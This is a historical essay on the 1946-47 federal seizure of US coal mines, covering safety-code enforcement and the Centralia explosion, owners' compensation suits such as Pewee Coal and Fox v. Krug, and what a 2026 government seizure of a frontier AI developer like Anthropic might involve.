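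The operators and the union began separate talks in the spring of 1947, as the government's authority neared its end. Companies producing about three quarters of the country's soft coal joined the main conference, while the southern group held out for its own contract. According to Brinley, the union again won major concessions on safety and welfare in the 1947 contract. This time the owners agreed to the terms themselves instead of having a federal Administrator sign for their mines.

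## Who answered for safety: the Centralia mine explosion

The Krug-Lewis Agreement made the Coal Mines Administrator responsible for enforcing safety rules that the owners had refused to accept in bargaining. Eight months after the rules took effect, coal dust exploded in a seized mine at Centralia, Illinois, and killed 111 men. State and federal inspectors had reported dangerous conditions there, and several people had the power to stop the work.

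### From the inspector to the Administrator

The agreement gave the Director of the Bureau of Mines until June 28, 1946, to issue a safety code. He missed the date by almost four weeks. Wieck's chronology mentions a preliminary code of June 26, but Moreell later told the managers to disregard an order of that date because nobody had authorized it. The final Federal Mine Safety Code, dated July 24, took effect on July 29. It fit in a miner's pocket and had articles on timbering, blasting, ventilation, coal dust, haulage, electricity and fire.

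Congress had not made the code law. It bound the managers only because the Administrator had put it into effect at the mines the government held, and he alone could enforce it. For an ordinary violation, Article XIV set out these steps:

1. The federal inspector reported the violation to the operating manager, or to the official in charge at the mine, and recommended how to correct it.
2. If the manager did not correct it promptly, the inspector reported it to the Director of the Bureau of Mines.
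3. The Director reviewed the report, investigated further if he thought it advisable, and sent his findings and recommendations to the Administrator.
4. A manager who disputed the violation explained his position to the Administrator in writing.
5. The Administrator made any investigation and held any hearings he considered necessary, and then took "appropriate action" to enforce the code.

The inspector and the manager had to act promptly, but the article set no time limit for the Director or the Administrator. The Krug-Lewis Agreement required only that violations end "with all reasonable dispatch." A report could therefore wait in Washington for months without anyone clearly breaking the rules.

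The code had a faster procedure for "imminent and serious danger." The inspector warned the manager and telephoned the Director, who immediately told the Administrator. The Administrator or his representative then had to get the men out of the unsafe area until the danger had passed. Unless the manager withdrew the men himself, they stayed until the Administrator or his representative acted, so Westfield's later statement that inspectors could temporarily close a dangerous mine overstates their power.

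The speed of the response therefore depended on how the inspector described what he had found. The Administrator had to act at once on a report of imminent danger, but a report that described the same conditions as violations went through the slower procedure.

### The miners' committee and the exceptions

The miners could also stop dangerous work themselves, through the safety committee that the local union chose at each mine. The committee could inspect the workings and equipment, and it could have men withdrawn from immediate danger without the agreement of an inspector or anyone in Washington.

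Before canceling or limiting a committee's authority for misuse, the Administrator had to consider "the inherently hazardous character of coal mining." This wording probably discouraged committees from treating a common hazard, such as dust, as an immediate danger. The committee members also worked at the mine, and the men they withdrew might lose wages.

The code also let the Administrator suspend a provision at particular mines while the Bureau of Mines was reviewing it, either to prevent "irreparable damage or great injustice" or to carry out the purposes of Truman's seizure order. Truman had seized the mines to keep them producing coal, so the second ground arguably let the Administrator put output ahead of a safety rule.

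Article XV excused a manager who could not obtain the equipment the code required, such as rock-dusting machines, flame safety lamps or electrical equipment approved for use in mines. It also gave him time to plan changes and install new machinery, provided he started promptly and kept at it. These allowances were reasonable for a code that applied to thousands of very different mines, but they also let a manager answer many complaints by saying he was working on them.

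In a memorandum issued with the code, Moreell acknowledged that the code had been hard to write, partly because the mines had to keep up maximum production "consistent with reasonable safety conditions." He strongly recommended closed electric cap lamps in all mines but did not require them where nobody had found gas. He made "no claim of infallibility" for the code and expected to revise it with experience.

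### What the inspections found

By the day of the Centralia explosion, federal inspectors had made 1,723 inspections under the code and found 46,521 violations, an average of 27 per inspection. Only two mines complied fully. Lewis gave these figures at a press conference, citing a letter from the Director of the Bureau of Mines.

The code covered everything from surface buildings to explosives, and a minor fault in a building and a tunnel thick with coal dust could each count as one violation, so the total does not measure how dangerous the mines were. But the figures do show that almost no company had brought its mine up to the standard in eight months, and that the inspectors had reported these failures.

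They also suggest that the Bureau had too few inspectors. The government held 2,531 mines in early April 1947. Even if every inspection had been at a different seized mine, about 800 mines would have gone uninspected. At about 50 inspections a week, visiting every seized mine once would have taken nearly a year, and inspectors also had to return to check whether the manager had corrected anything.

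### The explosion

The Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine lay about 540 feet underground at the south edge of the town. On the afternoon of March 25, 1947, 142 men were inside. The day shift was ending, and most were waiting at the mantrips, the trains that would take them back to the shaft, while the shot firers lit the fuses of explosive charges in the coal.

At 3:26 p.m. a fuse blew in the circuit that powered the mine's ventilating fan. The assistant superintendent, who was in the powerplant, realized that something had happened below. He telephoned the district mine inspector, then went down the shaft and found smoke and dust at the bottom.

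The Bureau of Mines investigators concluded that one of the charges had probably ignited coal dust, according to the summary of their report in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*. The charge either had too little coal in front of it to absorb its force or blew out the coal dust that the men had packed into the hole as a plug. The flame spread on coal dust through four of the mine's six working sections. Burns and the force of the blast killed 65 men, and afterdamp, the poisonous gas an explosion leaves behind, killed 45 more. Rescuers brought out eight men, one of whom died. The other 24 men in the mine escaped unaided.

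A company could reduce the risk of a dust explosion by hauling the coal dust away, wetting it, or covering it with rock dust, a powdered stone that does not burn. The investigators found that the company had hauled away very little coal dust and had used no water. It had spread rock dust in the main haulage tunnels but stopped 500 to 1,000 feet short of the faces, where the men cut the coal. It had put none in the rooms, the chambers that opened off the tunnels.

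The explosion died out when it reached the rock-dusted tunnels. The investigators' final report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*, estimated that it stopped 6,400 feet from the bottom of the shaft. Rock dust had worked where the company had applied it, so more of it would probably have saved many of the men. The investigators found that both the dust conditions and the blasting methods violated Illinois law and the federal code.

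### Who had received warnings

Driscoll Scanlan, a state mine inspector, had campaigned in letters and reports for the company to rock-dust the mine, according to a book review in the Illinois Times. After the explosion, he told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that he had predicted it and had asked Robert Medill, director of the Illinois Department of Mines and Minerals, to close the mine. By his account, Medill answered, "We'll just have to take that chance." Medill denied some of Scanlan's charges and did not recall a warning that Scanlan said he had given at a meeting in Belleville. Scanlan's request suggests he did not think he could close the mine and keep it closed on his own authority.

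About a year before the explosion, William Rowekamp wrote to Governor Dwight Green on behalf of the union's Local 52 (Boomhower, 2018). The miners asked Green "to please save our lives" by making Medill's department enforce the law before the mine had a dust explosion. After the disaster, Green said an investigating committee had told him the complaint "sounds a good deal worse than it really is." Green was the official best placed to help the miners when they wrote, because the federal government did not hold the mine then and federal inspectors could only make recommendations.

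The federal government took possession about two months later. In November 1946 the Interior Department received an inspector's report on the mine. Lewis described the report to Congress in testimony reproduced in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*. The inspector had found too much coal dust, no rock-dusting and poor ventilation. At one point the air was moving too slowly to register on his instrument. The company was also setting off explosives while men were underground.

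Lewis exaggerated some of this. He told Congress that there was "no air in that mine," which a reading at one point could not show. The company had also rock-dusted some of the tunnels before the explosion. But the Bureau's investigators later confirmed his two most important points, the coal dust and the blasting.

According to Lewis, Krug told the Senate committee that he had not moved to enforce the code because the inspector had not reported imminent danger. That explains only why Krug did not use the faster procedure. The code also required the Administrator to correct ordinary violations, and the Administrator could replace a manager who ignored them. Krug had approved the code himself, and the Bureau of Mines and the Coal Mines Administration both belonged to his department. He might still have answered that Captain Collisson was Administrator by then, or that the Director had not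 sent the recommendations the code called for.

The dispute over the word "imminent" arose partly from the nature of coal dust. A cracked roof may show signs that it is about to fall, but coal dust can lie in a tunnel for years until one badly placed charge sets it off. An inspector who saw the same dust on every visit could easily consider it dangerous without expecting an explosion that week. Lewis argued that danger was always imminent under such conditions because the explosion "may come at any moment." His view fits the hazard better, but acting on it would have required the Administrator to remove men from a great many mines.

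Lewis had copies of the inspector's reports too, and several newspaper columnists blamed him for doing nothing. He replied that the autumn strike had kept the men out of the mines and that he had hoped to negotiate better safety terms. The strike did stop work at Centralia, but safety was not prominent among its aims. In October the union's convention had called for changes to the welfare fund, wages, hours, vacations, the position of supervisors and unspecified "other matters." After the strike, Lewis could still have urged the Centralia safety committee to have the men withdrawn from the dusty sections. The agreement, which the court had ordered the union to keep, gave the committee that power.

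State inspectors found unsafe conditions again about a week before the explosion. A company officer said afterward that the company had been working on their recommendations, "but all cannot be accomplished within a few days." But by then at least four months had passed since the federal inspector reported the dust. The company would also have had trouble claiming the exception for unobtainable equipment, because it had already rock-dusted part of the mine.

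### The closures of April 1947

After the explosion, the union stopped work at all the soft-coal mines from midnight on March 31 to midnight on April 6. It relied on a contract clause that let it designate memorial periods. On April 3, Krug indefinitely closed 518 mines, which employed 102,000 men, about a quarter of the soft-coal workforce.

The order was easier to give because the mines were already idle, and closing them could not reduce output until April 7. Krug was also under pressure from Congress, where both houses had appointed committees to investigate whether federal officials had been negligent. A Senate subcommittee began hearings in Centralia on the day of his order, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Committee on Public Lands' *Investigation of Mine Explosion at Centralia, Ill* (1947).

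Officials chose the 518 mines from federal inspectors' reports. They looked for poor ventilation, too little rock dust, unsafe blasting, and smoking or open lights in mines with gas. All of these raised the risk of an explosion, so the list was a better guide to danger than the count of violations. Krug let the other 2,013 mines reopen on easier terms.

| | 518 closed mines | 2,013 other mines |
|---|---|---|
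| Earliest reopening | No date set | April 7, after the memorial stoppage |
| Safety review | The manager consulted the miners' safety committee about the hazards | The manager reviewed the latest federal and state inspections and consulted the committee |
| Approval to reopen | The committee joined the manager in certifying the mine, or a federal inspector returned and officials authorized reopening | The manager certified in writing that the mine was not "unduly hazardous" and that no danger was imminent |

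At the 2,013 mines, Krug was asking company presidents to vouch for the safety of their own operations. The presidents knew the workings better than an area officer did, but their companies lost money every day the mines stayed shut. A manager had to consult the safety committee but did not need its agreement. He did have to sign a written certificate judging the danger, which would have made it harder for him to blame Washington after another explosion.

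Krug's administration invited the union to suggest more mines for the closed list. Lewis refused and recommended closing every mine that violated the code. Only two mines fully complied, so that would have stopped almost the whole industry. The code didn't support his recommendation, since it gave managers time to comply and plainly allowed them to keep operating in the meantime. But Lewis had a good reason not to name more mines, because the union would then have shared the blame for an explosion at any mine it left off.

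The local committees at the closed mines faced the same difficulty. A few miners now had to help decide the technical question of whether dust and gas in their mine might explode, and their friends could die if they were wrong. Many were reluctant to certify their mines as safe. Some people in Washington accused the miners of deliberately prolonging the shutdown, but Wieck thought the committees' reluctance was natural.

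The directors of several state mine inspection departments also disputed the federal findings on mines in their states. Some may have been right about particular mines, since the federal list depended on reports that could be months old. They also had their reputations to protect, because each closure implied that a state had let a dangerous mine run. Within days Krug gave them another reason to complain when he asked the governors of 15 states to correct dangerous conditions at 162 mines that the government did not hold and he had no power to close.

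Coal production was below normal after April 7, but government lawyers told a federal court on April 24 that it had been "about normal" since April 14. Many of the 518 mines may have reopened within two weeks, or other mines may have made up the lost output. If the companies corrected the worst hazards that quickly, Krug could have ordered the same work in the autumn with little disruption. The closures did little for safety if the mines reopened without those corrections.

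Coal Age (2012) reports that 1,165 miners were killed in 1947, when the country mined more coal than in any earlier year except 1944. About nine in ten of those miners died in accidents other than the Centralia explosion.

### Why nobody closed the mine

Martin's account, *The blast in Centralia no. 5* (Harper's Magazine, 1948), is subtitled "A mine disaster no one stopped." According to Boomhower, Martin praised Scanlan and criticized Scanlan's superiors. Lawyers, Guns & Money blames the employer, calling it "utterly indifferent" to the miners' lives.

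The company had the simplest remedy, since it could have spread more rock dust or changed its blasting without asking anyone. But rock-dusting was slow and expensive, and the company still had to pay for it. The company president's federal title made him answerable to the Administrator, but that could change how he ran the mine only if he expected the Administrator to act.

Unclear responsibility partly explains the failure. State officials, federal officials, the company and the union all knew something about the mine, and each could point to someone else with the power to act. The agreement had left state mining laws in force alongside the federal code, so Medill's department and Krug's both had duties at Centralia. But the federal code clearly gave only the Administrator the power to enforce it, and his failure to do so did not depend on what Medill or Lewis had done.

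The demand for coal made officials and companies reluctant to stop work. A spokesman for the Illinois operators, who had 30 large mines on the closed list, blamed the six-day week for leaving too little time for safety maintenance. This is plausible, since men can't easily clean and rock-dust a tunnel while others are cutting and hauling coal in it. The 17-day strike had left the mine idle, but it also took away the men who would have done the cleaning.

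Still, closing Centralia for two weeks would hardly have affected the national coal supply. Fewer than 150 of the industry's 400,000 men were underground there that afternoon. The demand for coal better explains why Krug had no general policy of closing dusty mines. If he had closed Centralia for its dust in November, he would have had trouble explaining why hundreds of similar mines stayed open.

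Inspectors had visited the Centralia mine and reported what was wrong with it, so a shortage of inspectors does not explain the explosion. Van Kleeck wanted Congress to pay for more inspectors and give the Bureau of Mines power to enforce its findings. Another inspector at Centralia would most likely just have reported the same problems, but both changes would have helped at other mines, including the hundreds that were probably never inspected under the code.

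Within nine days of the explosion, officials listed the most dangerous mines, using reports that the department already had. They could have made a similar list in the winter if Krug or Collisson had asked for one. The Coal Mines Administration may still have had too few people to act on those reports. Its naval staff knew little about mining, and someone had to pick out the deadliest of the more than 46,000 violations that inspectors had found by March.

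The best explanation is that Krug and Collisson were unwilling to use the power they had. Before the explosion, Krug had treated the lack of a report of imminent danger as a reason to leave Centralia open. Neither Congress nor the union gave him new authority between the explosion on March 25 and April 3, when he closed 518 mines for the kinds of hazard that the inspector had reported at Centralia in November.

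## What happened to owners who lost money or refused to cooperate

A company president who cooperated kept control of his mine and any profit it made, but could recover very little from the government if it lost money. A president who refused could lose control of the mine until the seizure ended. The best evidence comes from two small companies: Frank Garland's Pewee Coal Company in Tennessee, which sued for its losses, and Ralph Fox's company in West Virginia, whose mine naval officers took over after he disobeyed orders.

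### Pewee's losses in 1943

Pewee lost $36,128.96 during the first seizure, from May 1 to October 12, 1943. In September 1945 it sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In February 1950 the United States Court of Claims awarded the company $2,241.26, about 6 percent of the loss, for the extra amount it had paid its employees to comply with federal directives.

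The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which upheld the award in 1951 by five votes to four. The justices disagreed about what the government owed, but all nine agreed that it had taken the mine, even though Garland's company had gone on running it.

| Justices | Amount owed to Pewee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson | The whole loss, $36,128.96 | A government that takes over a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses |
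| Reed | $2,241.26 | The government should pay only for losses that its own actions caused |
| Burton, Vinson, Clark, Minton | Nothing | Pewee had not shown that the seizure cost it any money |

Four justices, one short of a majority, thought Pewee was entitled to the whole loss. They voted to uphold the $2,241.26 award because the company had not asked the Supreme Court for more, and Reed cast the deciding vote.

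Several of the justices had also heard the government's case against Lewis in 1947. Black and Douglas had said then that the government was operating the mines for its own account, and they now wanted it to pay. Vinson had held that the government was the miners' employer, but he voted to give Pewee nothing. Tom Clark, who had argued the case against Lewis as Attorney General, voted the same way. These positions are consistent if an employer in a labor dispute need not bear the business's losses.

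Black's rule would have hurt profitable companies, because it would have entitled the government to their earnings. He made an exception for companies that had made other arrangements with the government, which probably covered those that had accepted sole financial responsibility under Ickes's regulations. A company that expected a profit therefore had good reason to sign an agreement. The National Archives lists indexes to agreements among the finance records of the first two Coal Mines Administrations, so there were probably many.

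### The 1958 judgment

Pewee's claims for the three later seizures took until 1958. The United States Court of Claims found the following losses and costs.

| Period | Coal mined (tons) | Net loss | Cost of federal directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1943 – June 21, 1944 | about 42,000 | $4,365.14 | $1,080.00 |
| April 10 – June 13, 1945 | 7,298 | $3,077.14 | none |
| May 22, 1946 – June 30, 1947 | 30,265 | $64,298.02 | $3,065.48 |
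| Total | about 79,600 | $71,740.30 | $4,145.48 |

A fire closed the mine for about five months of the last period, which probably explains much of the loss. The court awarded Pewee $4,145.48 plus interest at 4 percent a year from the end of the second and fourth seizures. By 1958 the interest would have been roughly $1,900. Over all four seizures, Pewee lost $107,869.26 and recovered $6,386.74 before interest, or about 6 percent of its losses.

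When the government takes property temporarily, courts usually award the rent the owner could have charged for it. The court doubted that anyone would have rented Pewee's mine. The miners were on strike, the mine needed expensive repairs that would pay off only over a long lease, and both landowners who leased the coal to Pewee had to consent to a subtenant.

Pewee had evidence that some people would have paid 35 cents a ton to take over its lease for the long term, while it paid its landlords 10 cents. If the landlords had let Pewee keep the whole difference, it would have received just under $20,000 for the coal mined in the three periods, nearly five times the award. But Pewee could not show that the landlords would have agreed or what share they would have wanted.

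The court also found nothing to suggest that Pewee would have lost less money without the seizures, or that it could have worked the mine at all, since the strike would probably have continued. The lease supports this finding. Pewee guaranteed its landlords royalties on 100,000 tons a year, or $10,000, however little coal it mined. If that guarantee applied during a strike, Pewee would have owed about $6,400 for the period of the second seizure alone with the mine idle, which is more than it lost by operating.

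Still, the court took a narrow view of what the government had cost the company. It counted increases in vacation pay and, for the fourth seizure, welfare and retirement payments, but not the higher wages that Ickes and Krug had agreed with Lewis. Garland had complained in November 1943 that the new wage contract raised his costs without producing more coal. The court did not explain why it left these wages out. It may have assumed that Pewee would have had to pay similar wages to end the strike, or that higher coal prices covered them.

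Pewee never accepted sole financial responsibility or filed the papers due when the government returned its mine, even after an official reminded it in August 1945. Its refusal seems to have made little difference to what it recovered, because a company that signed could still reserve a claim for damage caused by a specific federal order, and that was roughly all the courts gave Pewee.

The ruling gave officials a small reason to care about the costs they imposed. If every company had recovered its welfare-fund payments as Pewee did, the government would have owed a great deal. But companies had only six years to sue, and by 1958 it was too late for any that had not yet done so.

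### What Garland gained and lost

Garland paid for the litigation himself. He and three other creditors had given up claims against Pewee totaling $50,761.11 in exchange for whatever the company recovered for the first seizure. If Pewee passed on the whole $2,241.26 it recovered, they received about four cents on the dollar, before legal costs.

Garland filed the two later suits in Pewee's name after selling his shares, the first without the company's authorization. Pewee's new head had promised to hand him the proceeds, and the government argued that Pewee had no real interest in the claims. The court disapproved of the arrangement but let the suits go on, because federal law made any assignment of a claim against the government void and the claims therefore still belonged to Pewee.

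In November 1947, less than five months after the government gave up the mine, the Diamond Coal Mining Company began buying Pewee's shares at their face value of $100 each. Garland's 30 percent stake would have brought him about $69,000, more than ten times what Pewee recovered from the government for all four seizures. Pewee had never made a profit, so the buyer was presumably paying for its lease and the coal still in the ground. Pewee still had a claim to both because Garland had cooperated.

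He had also kept most of his freedom to manage. The court found that officials had required him to fly the flag, post a notice and provide additional benefits, but had otherwise left him "free, generally speaking, to exercise his discretion." This slightly understates the officials' role, since the court's detailed findings also include their instructions on fines, miners' tools and pay for interrupted shifts. The court made an exception for those instructions when it described his freedom during the second seizure. They all concerned labor, and the court recorded no federal order about where to dig, what machinery to buy or whom to sell to.

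Garland had freedom but no federal help. Officials may have ignored his request for $5,000 because they had no time for a company that mined fewer than 200 tons a day. They may have given more attention to a large steel company's mines.

### Why officials removed Ralph Fox

According to *Fox v. Krug* (Baker, 1947), Fox started in the coal business in 1939 with nine pigs. He traded two of them for a pony and one for a mine car. By 1946 he owned Fox No. 3, a mine in northern West Virginia that employed about 15 men and produced an average of 3,110 tons a month. It was seven miles from the nearest railroad, so he moved all his coal by truck.

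Krug overlooked Fox's mine in May 1946. An official posted a seizure notice there in June and took it down in late July, saying he had made a mistake. Then on August 2 Krug ordered the seizure of about 70 mines he had left out, including Fox's, and the Coal Mines Administrator named Fox operating manager.

Fox did not decline the post within the ten days allowed, but he told officials that he had no contract with the UMW and would not be bound by the Krug-Lewis Agreement. He had signed a UMW contract in November 1945, but on behalf of his sister, who owned the mine at the time. On August 29 he telegraphed Moreell, in words a Coal Mines Administration official had dictated, asking to be relieved of his duties as operating manager. The administration still left him in charge for another four months.

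According to Parker (1947), in *Krug v. Fox*, Fox during that time disobeyed orders to pay into the welfare fund, to deduct union dues from wages and to take back a miner after an umpire found he should not have been dismissed. Baker, however, found that Fox did deduct dues for the men whom the union certified as members, and that the umpire had held his hearing without Fox present.

The money at stake was small. Fox owed the fund five cents a ton, or about $155 a month, while his profit in December 1946 was 78 cents a ton, or roughly $2,900. He seems to have cared more about deciding whom he employed and whether the union's contract applied to him. Officials had reason to insist because if one owner could ignore the agreement, others could stop paying too, and Lewis would have had a new grievance weeks after the courts had forced him to end a strike.

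On January 6, 1947, a Navy lawyer, three naval officers in uniform and two armed state policemen came to the mine and told Fox that he was no longer its manager. When he threatened to chain the driveway, they said they would break the lock. He gave up the keys after telephoning his attorney. Ickes's regulations had directed the regional manager, if a company would not cooperate, to keep out anyone who was not contributing to the mine's operation and to see that coal production continued.

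### Fox's mine under the Navy

The administration hired J. A. Crouse as general superintendent at $750 a month and kept Fox's foreman. It added an assistant foreman and two mechanics, and assigned two naval officers and two enlisted men. These nine people ran a mine that had employed about 15 men under Fox.

The mine's results soon got worse, by Baker's figures.

| | January 7–31, 1947 | February 1–15, 1947 |
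|---|---|---|
| Coal produced (tons) | 5,082 | 2,062 |
| Sales | $16,034.78 | $6,737.81 |
| Production cost, without Navy pay | $16,858.95 | $9,713.13 |
| Loss, without Navy pay | $824.17 | $2,975.32 |
| Loss, with Navy pay | $2,360.69 | $3,782.57 |

The Navy mined more coal in its first 25 days than Fox had in an average month, but each ton cost more to produce than it sold for. Administrative expenses rose from $680 a month to $4,509.50 with Navy pay included, more than six times Fox's figure, though Baker put it at about five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Navy, because Fox paid himself nothing and six weeks is a short trial for new managers.

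The mine's physical deterioration is harder to excuse. A federal inspector had rated it excellent under Fox. On January 31 both sides inspected it and found water, bad timbering, sunken track, unguarded wiring and broken machinery. In February the new managers miscalculated and tunneled through into an abandoned surface working. Government witnesses said the hole had made the mine easier to pump, but Baker expected spring rain to pour through it.

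The Navy also rehired four men whom Fox had dismissed, and discharged at least one satisfactory worker to make room for them. According to undisputed testimony, three of the four had beaten another employee with a metal pipe. Baker concluded that officials had taken over the mine mainly to get the men their jobs back. He plainly sympathized with Fox, but Parker's list of reasons also concerned only the union and its members.

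In two cases, at least, officials enforced the union's contract more firmly than the safety code. They removed the manager of a well-kept mine over that contract, two months after an inspector had reported coal dust in the Centralia mine. The Centralia company kept control of its mine, which exploded in March.

### What the courts did for Fox

Fox sued five days after his removal, and on March 8 Baker ordered the government to return the mine. Baker held that the August 1946 seizure had existed only on paper and that the real seizure took place in January, after Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities and the power to seize mines had lapsed.

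The government appealed, and the appeals court suspended Baker's order, so the Navy stayed. Parker then reversed the decision, reasoning that officials could not have seized a whole industry quickly if they had first needed to send someone to every mine. Fox had received notice, had not objected in time and had kept working as manager, so the government had held the mine since August.

Fox also argued that the mine's output had long since recovered, so the sixty-day limit had passed. Parker replied that "productive efficiency" included stable labor relations as well as tonnage. He relied on an opinion from an earlier seizure, in which Attorney General Francis Biddle had argued that returning a mine was pointless if a new strike would force the government to seize it again. On that reading, an owner on good terms with his own miners could still lose his mine for months because of a national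 dispute.

Because the seizure was lawful, Parker treated the suit as one against the United States, which had not consented to be sued. He dissolved the injunction and told Fox that he could sue for compensation. That was little comfort to Fox, who owed slightly more than $70,000, secured by his equipment and the coal he sold. At his average output and December's profit margin, he would have earned about $2,400 a month. Coal prices were high, and Baker thought the mine could not compete once they fell.

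Fox would have had a stronger claim than Pewee because his mine had been making money and federal managers ran it at a loss. But Pewee's first case took almost six years to reach a final decision. It is unclear whether Fox ever sued for compensation or how much, if anything, he received.

### How many managers lost their posts

Fox's removal is the only one clearly documented. The total number of managers removed is unknown, as is the number of naval officers who replaced company presidents. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in January 1947 that the government had seized "some 2200" mines in May 1946, so even twenty removals would have been fewer than one per hundred mines.

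Fox may not have been the only one removed. BusinessWeek's *Coal Faces Another Crisis* (1947), published twelve days after his removal, reported that the Navy had become stricter with operators who violated the government's contract with the union. That could mean the Navy removed several operators, or that it removed only Fox and warned others.

The Carter Coal Company is another possible but doubtful case. Truman did not mention any refusal by the company when he repossessed its mines in July 1946 through Executive Order 9758, which the Truman Library reproduces. As in May, he told Krug to let the managements continue as far as possible.

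The Coal Mines Administration, Navy kept separate records on "government operation of the Carter Coal Company," which run to 1948. The National Archives lists them apart from the ordinary correspondence with coal companies, so officials evidently had unusual business with Carter. They may have run the mines, or they may only have needed a file for a legal dispute over the second seizure. The order and the catalogue entry do not show who managed the mines. The administration's final report, also in the Archives, is the most likely place to find out who did, and how many removals there were.

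Other owners resisted without giving officials a reason to remove anyone. The Charlotte Labor Journal (1946) reported that the union's magazine had accused mine operators of "stalling tactics" before Moreell signed the contract for foremen at Jones & Laughlin's mines. Moreell also signed an agreement covering technical and office workers at a Bethlehem Steel subsidiary. He did not need the company presidents' consent for either contract.

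### Whether the threat of removal worked

The small number of removals could mean that the threat of removal frightened managers into obeying, or that officials rarely punished those who disobeyed. The evidence supports different explanations for labor and for safety.

The threat probably had some effect on compliance with labor terms. Pewee followed the printed instructions on the Krug-Lewis Agreement although it was losing money and intended to sue. An owner with a profitable mine and large debts, like Fox, had even more to lose. But managers had other reasons to pay. The union could strike a mine that withheld benefits, and federal officials had allowed higher coal prices to help cover the cost.

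The threat of removal did little to improve safety. Inspectors found more than 46,000 violations in eight months, and managers who knew of uncorrected violations at their own mines could see that they still had their jobs. Krug and Collisson would have needed to remove a few managers for dangerous conditions before the others took the threat seriously.

The threat was also much stronger against one owner than against many. Fox's mine required four naval men and a new superintendent. At the same rate, replacing the managers of 100 small mines would have required 400 naval men and 100 superintendents who understood coal, and the Navy had few such people to send. If hundreds of owners had refused the welfare payments together, Krug could not have treated them all as he treated Fox. The owners never tried this, perhaps because each risked losing his mine if the others gave in.

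The welfare fund had collected $13.5 million by February 1947. If the whole industry had paid five cents a ton at normal output since June 1, 1946, except during the 17-day strike, the fund would have received about $20 million by the end of January. Late payments, vacations and mines the government did not hold must account for some of the gap, and owners who refused to pay may account for some of it too.

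The administration's records on the fund and its letters to the companies could help distinguish between these causes. If companies that had been withholding payments began to pay in the weeks after January 6, especially those near Fox's mine, the threat of removal very likely changed their conduct. A similar rise in payments from companies that had not heard about Fox would suggest another cause, such as the end of the strike.

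## What the coal arrangement implies for a seized frontier AI developer

By the start of December 2026, the United States government had not seized any frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains and deploys the most capable AI models. It had threatened one with emergency powers and made that company withdraw two models. Nobody has tried to run an AI company the way Ickes and Krug ran the mines, so any lesson for AI from the coal seizures is an inference from a different industry.

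### Federal pressure on AI developers in 2026

The company was Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei did not, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet national defense needs.

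The government routinely uses the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on conditions he chooses. Rozenshtein thought this broad allocation power slightly favored the government if it only wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions. Making Anthropic retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand one. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), said nobody had ever used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

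These powers would have let the government give Amodei orders, but not take over his company or replace him. Given the ruling in *Youngstown*, a president would probably need a new statute to seize and run an AI developer as Truman did the mines. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

In June, officials took a decision away from Anthropic without taking any part in running the company. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12 ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The restriction was temporary. The department did not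 publish its legal basis, which Rozenshtein thought was most likely export control law.

Trump also signed an executive order that June under which developers could volunteer to show the government new models before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written soon afterward, concluded that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization," but it took the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as a sign of contingency planning.

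Trump has shown more interest in owning shares. In June he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He later pointed to the chipmaker Intel as a model. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of Intel and got no board seat. A stake like that is nearly the reverse of the coal seizures, in which officials could overrule the managers but the companies kept the profits and losses.

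On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI. Trump answered two days later that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies," though it was unclear which powers he meant, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in December, as Phillips reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026). Trump was still using it in late October to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

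On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," named after his preferred term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group coordinates federal policy, reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Its report is therefore due at about the beginning of February 2027. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, and Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a charter that warns against overregulation. Neither account describes any authority to take over a company.

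Others wanted the government to do much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. On November 30, Amodei himself suggested letting the government block training or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted two days later that Congress still had not passed a new law.

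### How an AI developer differs from a coal mine

Ickes and Krug wanted the mines to produce coal as they had before the strikes, and so did the company presidents. Garland objected to his costs at Pewee, but he did not need persuading to mine coal. A government might also seize an AI developer to keep it doing what it already does, for example to keep a service running if the company was about to fail. But it might instead want to change how the company trains its models, or to stop the training. In 2026, Anthropic objected to what the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each wanted from it.

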